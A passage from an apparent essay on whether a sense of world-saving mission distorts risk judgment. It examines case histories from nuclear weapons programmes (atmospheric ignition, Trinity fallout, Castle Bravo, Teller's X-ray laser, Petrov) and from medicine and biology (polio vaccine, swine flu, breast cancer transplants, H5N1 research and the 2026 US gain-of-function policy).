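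Better study designs could separate the three explanations. To distinguish the first two, researchers could measure graduate students' grandiosity and calibration before they choose a career and again five years later. If those who joined world-saving projects were more grandiose from the start, that would be selection. If their grandiosity grew more than that of similar students who went elsewhere, the work would be a likelier cause.

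Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be very similar at the start, so a difference in calibration some years later would probably come from the funding and what followed. A laboratory could also randomly give some new employees an introduction full of talk about saving humanity and others a plain description of the same work. Both groups would then estimate risks that outsiders can check. To test the third explanation, researchers could send investors business plans that differ only in how grand their claims are.

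No study seems to have used any of these designs on people who believe that billions of lives depend on their work. Until one does, we can't tell whether a grandiose founder's poor judgment came from her sense of mission or was there before it.

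## Case histories from weapons programmes

People in weapons programmes have made real decisions with millions of lives at stake, and some of them left letters, memos and calculations. A case history can show whether a physicist's estimate of a danger changed with the evidence or with what she hoped was true, but not how she would have judged the danger if she had cared less about the outcome.

### What a case can test

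We can ask the same four questions about each case. What did people write at the time about the lives at stake? What risk did they estimate? What did less invested people estimate from the same facts? What check could have stopped them?

If believing in vast stakes makes people underestimate danger, those who hold the belief should give lower risk estimates than equally informed outsiders, and their estimates should fall as a deadline approaches, even without new evidence. If the belief makes people careful, they should look for dangers that outsiders miss. Documents from the time are the best evidence, because people who know the outcome often misremember how sure they were.

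Choosing cases because they ended badly is risky. Suppose the leaders of 90 out of 100 weapons projects believe that many lives depend on their work, and 10 projects end in disaster for unrelated reasons. On average, nine of those ten projects will have had leaders with that belief. A historian who studied only the disasters might blame the belief, although it was just as common in the projects that went well.

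The Manhattan Project, the Castle Bravo test, the X-ray laser and Stanislav Petrov's false alarm ended in very different ways, which makes the selection less one-sided, but they are famous cases rather than a random sample. No sample could include a bomb that ignited the atmosphere, because nobody would have survived to write about it.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Some heads of AI companies compare their work to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942, a few of the project's physicists were discussing bomb designs at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked whether an explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that released enough energy, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

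Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode in a 1991 interview published by Horgan (2015) in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer decided they had to press ahead in case Germany built a bomb first, while trying to quantify the risk.

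The people building the bomb thought of the danger themselves and took it seriously, but they kept working while the question was still open.

Teller later asked the physicist Emil Konopinski to study the problem more thoroughly, and in 1946 the two of them and Cloyd Marvin summarised the argument in a secret report. Hot air gains energy when nuclei fuse and loses it as radiation, so the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the report's calculations showed the losses were always larger. Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. At the most dangerous temperature they considered, the losses were still 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature.

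However, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that physicists could not rule out ignition without such data. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their 1946 report, written more than a year after the first explosion, by calling further work highly desirable. Researchers at Oak Ridge took the measurements in the 1950s and found fusion less likely than the report had assumed.

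Bethe sounded more certain as the years passed. Soon after the war, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported. Bethe (1946) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check. In 1976 he called ignition "simply impossible", and in 1991 he laughed at the idea. By then he had better data, so his growing certainty may have been justified. He also recalled being completely certain at the time of the first test, which is harder to confirm.

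Other insiders had some doubts. Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the scientists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash at the test and briefly thought that the atmosphere had ignited.

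Only other members of a secret project checked the calculations. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist outside it, raised a similar concern in 1946, before the navy exploded a bomb under water. He thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. But he admitted he knew little nuclear physics, so his greater concern isn't good evidence that the insiders were biased.

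### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as telling her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

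If Buck was right, Compton had set an explicit risk threshold for human extinction, and it was strict when measured by expected deaths. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war killed on an average day. Someone who also counted future generations might still have found the threshold far too lenient.

But Buck's account is doubtful. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton. The 1946 report compared energy gains with energy losses and didn't calculate a probability. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's. The figure appeared in print 14 years after the test, in someone else's words, and writers have since garbled it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck reported.

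The laws of physics either allow ignition or don't, which is why Bethe objected that it "is not a matter of probabilities". But a person can still be unsure whether a calculation is right. If one in 1,000 such calculations contained a serious error, and such an error left a one in 100 chance of ignition, the overall risk would be one in 100,000, or ten in a million. That is more than three times Compton's supposed limit, even if the calculation seems to rule ignition out.

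### Working on after the German threat had gone

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. By late 1944, according to The New York Review of Books, an American intelligence mission had found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) writes that British atomic scientists knew this by the summer of 1943 but made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they were told.

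Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left in December 1944. *Rotblat Account*, written four decades later, gives the reasons he thought others had stayed. The one he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their predictions would come true. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

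Some scientists replaced one life-saving purpose with another when the first disappeared. That could be motivated reasoning, but they may also have been responding to the facts, since the war with Japan was still killing people. If Rotblat was right, though, most scientists on the project didn't need a life-saving purpose to keep working.

Historians have questioned Rotblat's own account of why he left the bomb project. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of his biographer Andrew Brown that the British pushed him out because they were in a dispute with the Americans over French scientists and wanted only British members on their team. Rotblat also wrote that in March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, the project's head, say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, yet he stayed for another eight or nine months.

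In a 1998 interview for the National Security Archive, Rotblat gave a reason for the delay. He had doubted from the start that Germany would get a bomb in time, but he could not be sure that it wouldn't find a shortcut. He did not need to misjudge that chance to keep working on a weapon he was unhappy about, because a Nazi bomb would have done so much harm that even a small chance of one was reason enough.

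### Fallout at Trinity

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, also posed the more ordinary danger that radioactive dust could fall on people living nearby. Surviving documents show that both the estimate of this danger and the threshold for acting on it changed within weeks.

On 16 June, the Los Alamos scientists Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned of a "definite danger" that dust would fall on nearby towns and make evacuation necessary. According to the National Security Archive (2024), they suggested that a person could receive about 22 roentgens of radiation within hours, when the official limit was 0.1 roentgens a day.

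Three weeks later, Hirschfelder and Magee (1945) reversed their view in *Improbability of Danger from Active Material Falling from Cloud*, arguing that much of the radioactive material would probably form very small particles and stay in the air. They had a new physical argument, so this may have been an honest correction, but their first warning turned out to be closer to the truth. Hirschfelder later complained that very few people had believed their prediction of fallout, although by the time of the test he and Magee had themselves told the planners that the danger was improbable.

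The radiation limit moved in the same direction. James Nolan, a doctor at Los Alamos, based his safety plan on a limit of 5 roentgens in a single exposure. Groves responded to the plan by asking whether he was "a Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper owner. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved a recommendation to evacuate people only if their total dose reached 60 to 100 roentgens. A family that received 22 roentgens at once would have exceeded the first limit but not the second. The limits aren't strictly comparable, because the first applied to a single exposure and the second to a total dose, but the second was clearly more permissive.

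The schedule also made the test more dangerous. In a history of the medical group's work, the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1947) records that the planners gave up on the weather conditions Nolan had requested because they were under pressure to test as soon as possible. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked.

After the test, the chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, gave two different accounts. OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test* recounts that he told Groves no house his teams had checked had received a dangerous amount of dust, although the dust was potentially a serious hazard across a band about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He wrote privately to Nolan, "Boy what a narrow escape." He thought many people would have died if the wind had been steady. An official report can therefore make its author look less worried than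 he was, which makes it harder to infer beliefs from documents.

The army's survey had missed a couple named Ratliff, who lived with their grandson near a canyon where fallout was heavy. A doctor calculated that they received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable amount was 1.4. Their dose was below the evacuation threshold, so they stayed. The medical director, Louis Hempelmann, said years later that a few people had probably been overexposed but nobody could prove it. "So we just assumed we got away with it," he said. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute has since estimated that fallout could account for 9.7% of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945.

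These changes fit the idea that people under pressure find reasons to feel safe. But the records of the safety planning are mostly about secrecy, lawsuits and the schedule. Groves worried that an evacuation would attract reporters. The hope of ending the war may explain the urgency, but the documents don't show anyone arguing that the lives the bomb would save justified the risk to people nearby.

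### Castle Bravo

After the Trinity test in July 1945, Warren advised Groves to hold any future test at a site with nobody living within 150 miles. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was about 700 times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, and people lived on Rongelap, just over 100 miles to the east.

The designers had expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, and got 15 million. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal.

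Within hours, white radioactive ash was falling on Rongelap, where children played in it. The Americans evacuated the atoll about two days later, and many of the islanders developed burns and lost hair. Fallout also reached people on Ailinginae and Utirik atolls, 28 American servicemen on Rongerik, and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The boat was outside the announced danger zone. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

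Ignorance explains the underestimate of Bravo's explosion fairly well. The designers wanted a powerful bomb, so wishful thinking should have made their prediction too high. Another bomb in the same series produced only about a tenth of its predicted energy, which suggests that they were bad at predicting new designs. The team that fired Bravo also trusted the estimates with their own lives, sheltering in a bunker about 20 miles away, where fallout trapped them for hours.

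Ignorance is a weaker excuse for what happened on Rongelap. The navy had temporarily moved the islanders in 1946 as a precaution against two far smaller explosions, but nobody moved them before Bravo. The night before the test, forecasters reported that some winds were turning towards Rongelap, and the commanders decided to go ahead. Even the expected explosion, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, would have produced an enormous amount of fallout.

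Urgency probably contributed. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb with some hydrogen fuel in August 1953, and the Americans had thousands of people and many ships waiting in the Pacific. But even an organisation that doesn't believe its weapon will save lives can hurry because delay is expensive, or take less care because the people at risk have no power over it.

Many Marshall Islanders suspect that the United States deliberately exposed them to radiation, partly because American doctors began a formal study of them within days. In 1995, a presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments found no evidence that the exposure was deliberate, but the commanders may still have been reckless.

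The philosopher Toby Ord has compared the Castle Bravo test with the earlier question of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In both cases, leading weapons scientists calculated which nuclear reactions a bomb would set off. They were right that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, but badly wrong about how the lithium in Bravo would react. Two cases are too few to give a meaningful error rate, but Bravo shows that expert calculations about untested bombs could miss an important reaction. Bethe had good reasons to trust his result in 1945, but his colleagues' later mistake is a reason to doubt that complete certainty was justified.

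### Teller and the X-ray laser

Four decades after he asked whether a bomb might destroy the world, Teller promoted the X-ray laser, which he thought could protect people from nuclear attack. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California were studying whether a nuclear explosion in space could power such lasers to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Teller told President Reagan that these weapons could replace the threat of mutual destruction with "assured survival". In March 1983 Reagan announced a programme to make nuclear missiles obsolete, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative.

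That December, Teller wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the X-ray laser was entering its engineering phase, which implied that the basic science was settled. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapons design at Livermore, thought this was badly wrong and drafted a letter to correct it. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, wouldn't let him send it. In late 1984, Teller told other senior officials that a more advanced version, no bigger than a desk, might be able to shoot down the Soviet Union's entire force of land-based missiles. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel stopped that too. Woodruff resigned his post in 1985.

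This case comes closest to answering the third question. Woodruff worked at the same laboratory, had access to the same secret tests and supported research on the laser, but he thought a weapon was much further away. Other scientists questioned the test results because the instruments may have made the beam look brighter than it was. In 1987, an American Physical Society panel concluded that nobody had shown that a militarily useful X-ray laser was possible. The government later ended the programme without producing a weapon.

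Congress's General Accounting Office examined the dispute in 1988 and noted that other people at Livermore, including Woodruff, had also made optimistic statements about the laser. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist who reviewed the letters, sided firmly with Woodruff, as did the journalist William Broad, who argued in *Teller's War* that Teller had misled the government. Teller's defenders reply that he was describing what the laser might become.

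Teller exaggerated a benefit rather than understating a danger, but exaggerating a benefit also leads people to accept more risk. A president who expects a working shield may take more risks with arms control or spend less on other defences. Reagan refused to restrict his missile defence programme at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, where he and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The X-ray laser was probably not the main reason he refused, since he preferred defences that did not use nuclear explosions.

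We can't tell from the letters whether Teller believed his own claims about the X-ray laser or was overselling it to keep it funded. Either way, his career doesn't fit any simple theory of how grandiose people judge risk. He overestimated the laser, but he was also the first at Berkeley to ask whether the atomic bomb could kill everyone, and he helped write the report that showed why it couldn't. He may have judged dangers well but misjudged the promise of his own inventions.

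The main check on Teller's claims was Woodruff, a colleague who knew the facts. That check failed because Batzel could keep Woodruff's corrections inside the laboratory. Woodruff's objections became public only in 1987, years after officials had read Teller's letters.

### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. US-Soviet relations were very tense, and less than a month before, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

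Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missiles.

His reasoning was sound, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was one in 10,000, that the system would certainly detect one, and that it gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then have about a 9% chance of being real. If false alarms usually showed this few missiles, but only one real attack in 20 would start with so few, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

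Petrov said in later interviews that he had put the chance of a real attack at about 50% when he reported the alarm as false. If he remembered this correctly, he may have demanded very strong evidence before reporting an attack because a false report could have started a war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Retaliating against a real attack would not have saved the people the missiles were about to kill.

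Most participants in Weiner and Kütt's simulation of a missile attack, by contrast, chose to escalate. But Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he only had to judge whether an alarm was real, whereas the participants had to choose a response.

It is less clear that Petrov saved the world. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person or system could have triggered a launch, because Soviet procedures required confirmation from several sources. Petrov's superiors might also have doubted an attack by only five missiles. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and caution would have been harder if he had reported that the attack was real.

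The written record of the Petrov case is thin. Petrov didn't fill in his log during the alarm, and the army reprimanded him for it. The story became public only in the 1990s, so historians rely heavily on what he and a former commander remembered. The case is also famous because he was right, and the same decision might have been condemned if the missiles had been real.

### How many lives the bomb saved

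The usual justification for the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is that they made an invasion of Japan unnecessary and so saved more lives than they took. The claimed number of lives saved grew after the war.

In June 1945 American military planners estimated that invading Japan would kill between 25,000 and 46,000 Americans, depending on the plan. Two days after the Trinity test, Groves (1945), in *The Test*, told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that the result was "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations". Groves included his deputy Thomas Farrell's impressions, which mentioned saving thousands of American lives.

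In 1947 Stimson wrote in Harper's Magazine that he had been told to expect over a million American casualties, a figure that includes the wounded. Winston Churchill wrote in 1953 of a million American deaths and half as many British ones. Truman's 1955 memoirs put the figure at half a million American lives. While preparing a letter to an air force historian in 1953, Truman had first recalled a quarter of a million casualties, and his staff raised the upper end to a million to match Stimson.

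The historian Barton Bernstein calls the figure of half a million American lives a postwar myth. He argues that officials inflated the number to defend a decision they had already made. The 1953 letter supports his argument, since Truman's staff changed the figure to match a published article, not because they had found new evidence.

Other historians think Bernstein relies too heavily on the June estimates. D. M. Giangreco has found much larger projections from before the bombings. Former president Herbert Hoover, for example, warned Truman that an invasion could cost between 500,000 and a million American lives, though army staff thought this far too high. Richard Frank points out that intercepted messages in July and August revealed a huge Japanese build-up on Kyushu, where the invasion was to begin, so the planners' figures were already out of date. So the larger numbers were not all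 invented afterwards, but Stimson and Truman gave the public little idea of how uncertain those numbers were.

All these estimates assume that the alternative was an invasion. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet Union's entry into the war did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. If he is right, the bombings may have saved far fewer lives than estimated. The estimates also count mainly Allied soldiers. The bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, most of them civilians, while a longer war would have killed many more people in Japan and the countries Japan occupied.

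A figure that Truman's staff chose in 1953 can't have influenced his decision in 1945, but it can influence later ones. An official who believes the first atomic bombs saved a million lives has a reason to accept more danger from the next weapon, even if he judges that danger correctly.

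## Case histories from medicine and biology

Medical cases have an advantage over the weapons programmes, because we can often find out whether people who expected to save lives did so. Historians can't rerun 1945 without the atomic bombs and count the dead, but doctors can do something close to that by giving a new treatment to only some patients.

### Salk and the placebo

In the early 1950s, polio paralysed thousands of American children every year. Jonas Salk had made a vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, and the charity now called the March of Dimes planned to test it in 1954. Salk objected to giving some children a placebo, an injection without vaccine. He wrote to the charity's president that this would "make the humanitarian shudder".

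The charity first planned to offer the vaccine to second-grade pupils and compare them with first and third graders, who would get nothing. Thomas Francis, the epidemiologist in charge of the evaluation, wanted placebos. In the end, different areas used different designs, and more than 1.8 million children took part, according to *Controversies in Selecting Nobel Laureates*. About 400,000 of them received vaccine or placebo at random, and neither their families nor their doctors knew which they had received.

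In the placebo areas, 28 of every 100,000 vaccinated children caught polio, compared with 71 in the placebo group, a reduction of 61%. In the areas without placebos, the rates were 25 among vaccinated children and 54 among the first and third graders they were compared with, a reduction of 54%. The design without placebos understated the vaccine's benefit because only children whose parents agreed were vaccinated, while the first and third graders came from all kinds of families. Parents who agreed tended to be better off, and their children were more vulnerable to polio, probably because cleaner homes had kept them from being exposed to the virus as babies, when their mothers' antibodies would still have protected them.

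Salk was right, though, that using a placebo would leave some children unprotected. If the 200,000 children who received it had been given the vaccine, about 86 fewer of them would have caught polio. He was also right that the vaccine worked, so his hope of saving children had not led him to imagine a benefit.

*The clinical trials on gamma globulin for polio* (Mawdsley, 2017) describes an earlier polio trial, run by other researchers, that tested a blood product and involved more than 55,000 children. The researchers struggled to keep control of the experiment and afterwards hid the extent of its problems.

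### Live virus in the vaccine

On 12 April 1955, weeks before the summer polio season, Francis announced that Salk's vaccine was safe and effective. Government advisers discussed the vaccine for about two and a half hours that afternoon, and the government licensed it the same day.

Before the end of the month, some vaccinated children developed paralysis, usually starting in the injected arm. Their vaccine came from Cutter Laboratories in California, and some batches contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* puts the number of contaminated doses at about 120,000. Vaccinated children also passed the virus to their families, so at least 220,000 people were exposed to it. It severely paralysed 164 of them and killed 10. *Vaccine Hesitancy* also counts 10 deaths, but reports that 200 people were permanently disabled.

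In his safety calculation, Salk assumed that formaldehyde kills a constant share of the remaining virus each day. To use invented numbers, suppose it kills 90% a day and a dose starts with a million live particles. After six days one particle should remain, and after twelve days only one dose in a million should contain any. Nobody could confirm the second figure by testing, so manufacturers had to trust the theory. In practice, clumps of material shielded some of the virus, and the last of it died more slowly. The Swedish virologist Sven Gard had warned Salk about this, but Salk did not act on the warning.

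Safety tests could easily miss the remaining live virus. If one dose in 1,000 contains live virus, a test of 100 doses will miss it about 90% of the time. The field trial had required manufacturers to make consecutive batches that all passed. The licensing rules dropped this requirement, so a company could throw away failed batches without telling anyone and sell the rest. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had found that samples of Cutter's vaccine paralysed monkeys, but her superiors did not tell the licensing committee.

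*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the disaster, attributes it to several causes, including an inactivation process that the manufacturers did not fully understand. The officials thought there was almost no danger, and the urgency gave them little time to discover otherwise. They don't seem to have knowingly accepted a danger for the sake of the children they would save.

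The government withdrew Cutter's polio vaccine on 27 April, briefly halted the vaccination programme in May, and restarted it with stricter tests. The United States had about 29,000 polio cases in 1955 and fewer than 1,000 in 1962. A permanent halt would have been a far worse mistake than the hasty licence.

### Swine flu in 1976

Early in 1976, a flu virus related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One soldier died, 13 fell ill and up to 500 apparently caught the virus. By March, investigators had found no sign of it spreading between people anywhere else. President Ford's government nevertheless set out to vaccinate the whole population, about 213 million people, before the end of the year.

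The next administration's health secretary commissioned a study of what had gone wrong. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the resulting report, listed seven main features of the decision, including "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meagre evidence" and the zeal of health professionals to make their political superiors do the right thing.

The study shows how a risk estimate can grow as it passes from one person to the next. On 10 March, the government's vaccine advisers met. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures. Three days later David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), completed a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility". Two days after that, health secretary David Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus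 "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Nobody had learned anything new about the virus in those five days. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that an adviser who gave a 2% chance of a pandemic might also have given only a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as 1918, for a combined chance of one in 2,500.

Some of the advisers hoped to do more than stop one disease. Reuel Stallones saw an opportunity to repay society and to "strike a blow for epidemiology in the interest of humanity". Edwin Kilbourne, who thought a pandemic very likely, wanted to show the country the value of preventive medicine. He had also argued in the New York Times, based on three dates, that pandemics came every 11 years.

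Fear of blame also pushed officials toward vaccination. One official asked Sencer to imagine the public learning that the government had made a vaccine and left it in the refrigerator while people died. Mathews thought any probability above zero was enough to justify acting, because no politician could tell voters afterwards that a 2% or 5% risk had seemed too small to act on. This was a view about when to act, and he could hold it without misjudging the risk from the virus.

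The low threshold was easier to defend than the inflated estimate, because vaccinating everyone could have been better than doing nothing even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2%. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccination would have prevented half of those deaths. At a 2% chance, vaccination would have saved 500 lives in expectation. Later research suggested that the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disorder, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Vaccinating everyone would have caused about 2,100 cases and, if one patient in 20 died, about 100 deaths.

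The government could have made the vaccine and waited to use it. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would make them stockpile it instead of using it. A reporter who attended the meeting recalled that nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected waiting, because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travellers could spread the flu faster than that. Sencer's memo presented the programme as a single "go or no go" decision, though only the manufacturing had to start at once, while suitable eggs were available.

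Vaccinations began on 1 October, and the pandemic never came. By mid-December, more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* reports that early data suggested Guillain-Barré syndrome was about seven times as common among them as among other people. Officials then stopped the programme.

In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defended the programme thirty years later, arguing that officials should do too much rather than too little when people might die. They concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. They also recall that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the second item in Sencer's memo gives that pandemic's American death toll. They deserve more credit than they usually get for how the programme handled the nerve disorder.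 Its own staff had set up the monitoring system that detected the disorder, and officials acted on the findings.

### Transplants for breast cancer

In the late 1980s, some doctors began treating breast cancer with doses of chemotherapy so high that they destroyed the patient's bone marrow. The doctors removed some marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. Since chemotherapy kills cancer cells, much higher doses seemed likely to save women whom ordinary doses could not.

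Early results looked impressive, but the studies had no control groups. Suppose that with ordinary treatment, the stronger half of a group of patients would live 30 months and the frailer half 14, an average of 22. If doctors give transplants only to the stronger half, and the transplants do nothing, those patients will still live eight months longer than average. Real transplant patients had to be strong enough to survive the treatment. Doctors also examined them more thoroughly and excluded women whose cancer turned out to have spread further, which made the results look even better.

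Mayer (2005), in *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*, estimates that more than 20,000 women in the United States had the treatment. *The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*, an Oncology NEWS International interview with the researcher Richard Rettig, gives a figure of about 30,000. As many as five in 100 died from the treatment itself, according to *Testing Treatments*. At that rate, treating 30,000 women would have killed up to 1,500 of them.

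A randomised trial needed only several hundred patients, but too few women would join. A woman who joined had a 50% chance of getting ordinary chemotherapy, when she could be certain of getting the transplant outside the trial from a doctor who told her it was her best hope. Two trials that should have taken about three years to recruit their patients took seven.

Insurers at first refused to pay for an experimental treatment, and patients sued them. The Incidental Economist's *The rise and fall of bone marrow transplantation for breast cancer* quotes a federal judge who thought that waiting for statistical proof would leave patients "doomed to receive medical procedures that are not state of the art". The twelve insurers interviewed for GAO's *Health Insurance* (1996) said they had considered the early clinical evidence, but also the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. Each insurer that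 gave in made the treatment easier to get outside a trial, so women had less reason to join one.

By the end of the 1990s, four trials of high-dose chemotherapy had found no benefit over standard treatment. Two others had reported a benefit, but auditors found both fraudulent. *High-dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation*, by Farquhar, Marjoribanks and colleagues, later reviewed the trials in women whose cancer had spread. It found that high-dose chemotherapy delayed the cancer's return or growth, but found no significant evidence that it helped women live longer.

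Many patients knew the treatment might kill them, and someone who expects to die soon can reasonably accept a high risk for a chance of living longer. But the patients and their doctors misjudged the treatment's benefit.

Hospitals made money from transplants and researchers had reputations to protect, so compassion was not the only cause. But the patient advocates and judges who demanded access made the same mistake, though they had no such profits to gain. Mayer, an advocate who lost two friends after transplants, blames wishful thinking by patients and doctors as well as money and public pressure. The National Breast Cancer Coalition wanted to save the same women but refused to campaign for the treatment until trials had shown that it worked, and many people thought the coalition uncaring.

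### Making bird flu spread

In these medical cases, the danger fell mainly on people who received the treatment, but research on dangerous viruses can endanger people who had no part in it.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people.

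The researchers presented the work as protection against a pandemic. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could spread easily among mammals, and the experiments gave governments a reason to prepare. Health officials could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses, and vaccine makers could check whether their products would work. Defenders of the research also argued that such a virus might evolve naturally anyway, so avoiding the research would not keep people safe.

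Critics replied that a laboratory accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that publishing the methods might help someone start one on purpose. They also doubted the benefits, because few countries tested enough birds to spot a dangerous change in time, and a natural virus might become transmissible through different changes. Some of the same questions could be studied with safer methods.

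The two sides' estimates of the chance of a pandemic differed by a factor of millions. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that one laboratory doing such work had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. If the pandemic killed 2 million people, that would mean 200 to 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that they had not accounted for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and his calculation implied roughly one pandemic in 33 billion years.

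This case separates an insider's estimate from an outsider's more clearly than most, and the insider's was far lower. Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, and Lipsitch was a prominent opponent of the research. But as with the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, the chance of a mistake in Fouchier's reasoning is probably much larger than the risk he calculated. The absence of a pandemic so far can't settle the dispute, because even at a risk of one in 1,000 a year, one laboratory would have a 99% chance of working for ten years without causing a pandemic.

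### Pauses and a ban

An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details of the H5N1 papers. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Meanwhile, the board changed its mind, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

The American government paused funding for similar work on flu and two coronaviruses in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension, and on 20 July 2026 the government approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

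The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is work that changes a biological agent in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or infect new hosts, and that could seriously harm society. The 2011 flu experiments would very probably qualify. If a project only might have such a result, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. The ban does not cover privately funded research or most purely computational work.

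Scientists must still judge first whether their own proposals meet the definition, which is difficult for someone who believes the work will prevent a pandemic. The policy partly accounts for this by requiring researchers and their institutions to certify their answers under penalty of law, and by allowing the board to audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared harmless.

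CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension stays in force until that guidance is issued and the review system is working.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research. Even some scientists who want stricter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Under a footnote to the definition, possible medical benefits should be weighed against possible harm, so whether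 research is banned still depends partly on how much good someone expects it to do.

### Scientists who stopped first

Biologists had restrained themselves forty years before the first of those funding pauses. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that can live in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, called to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

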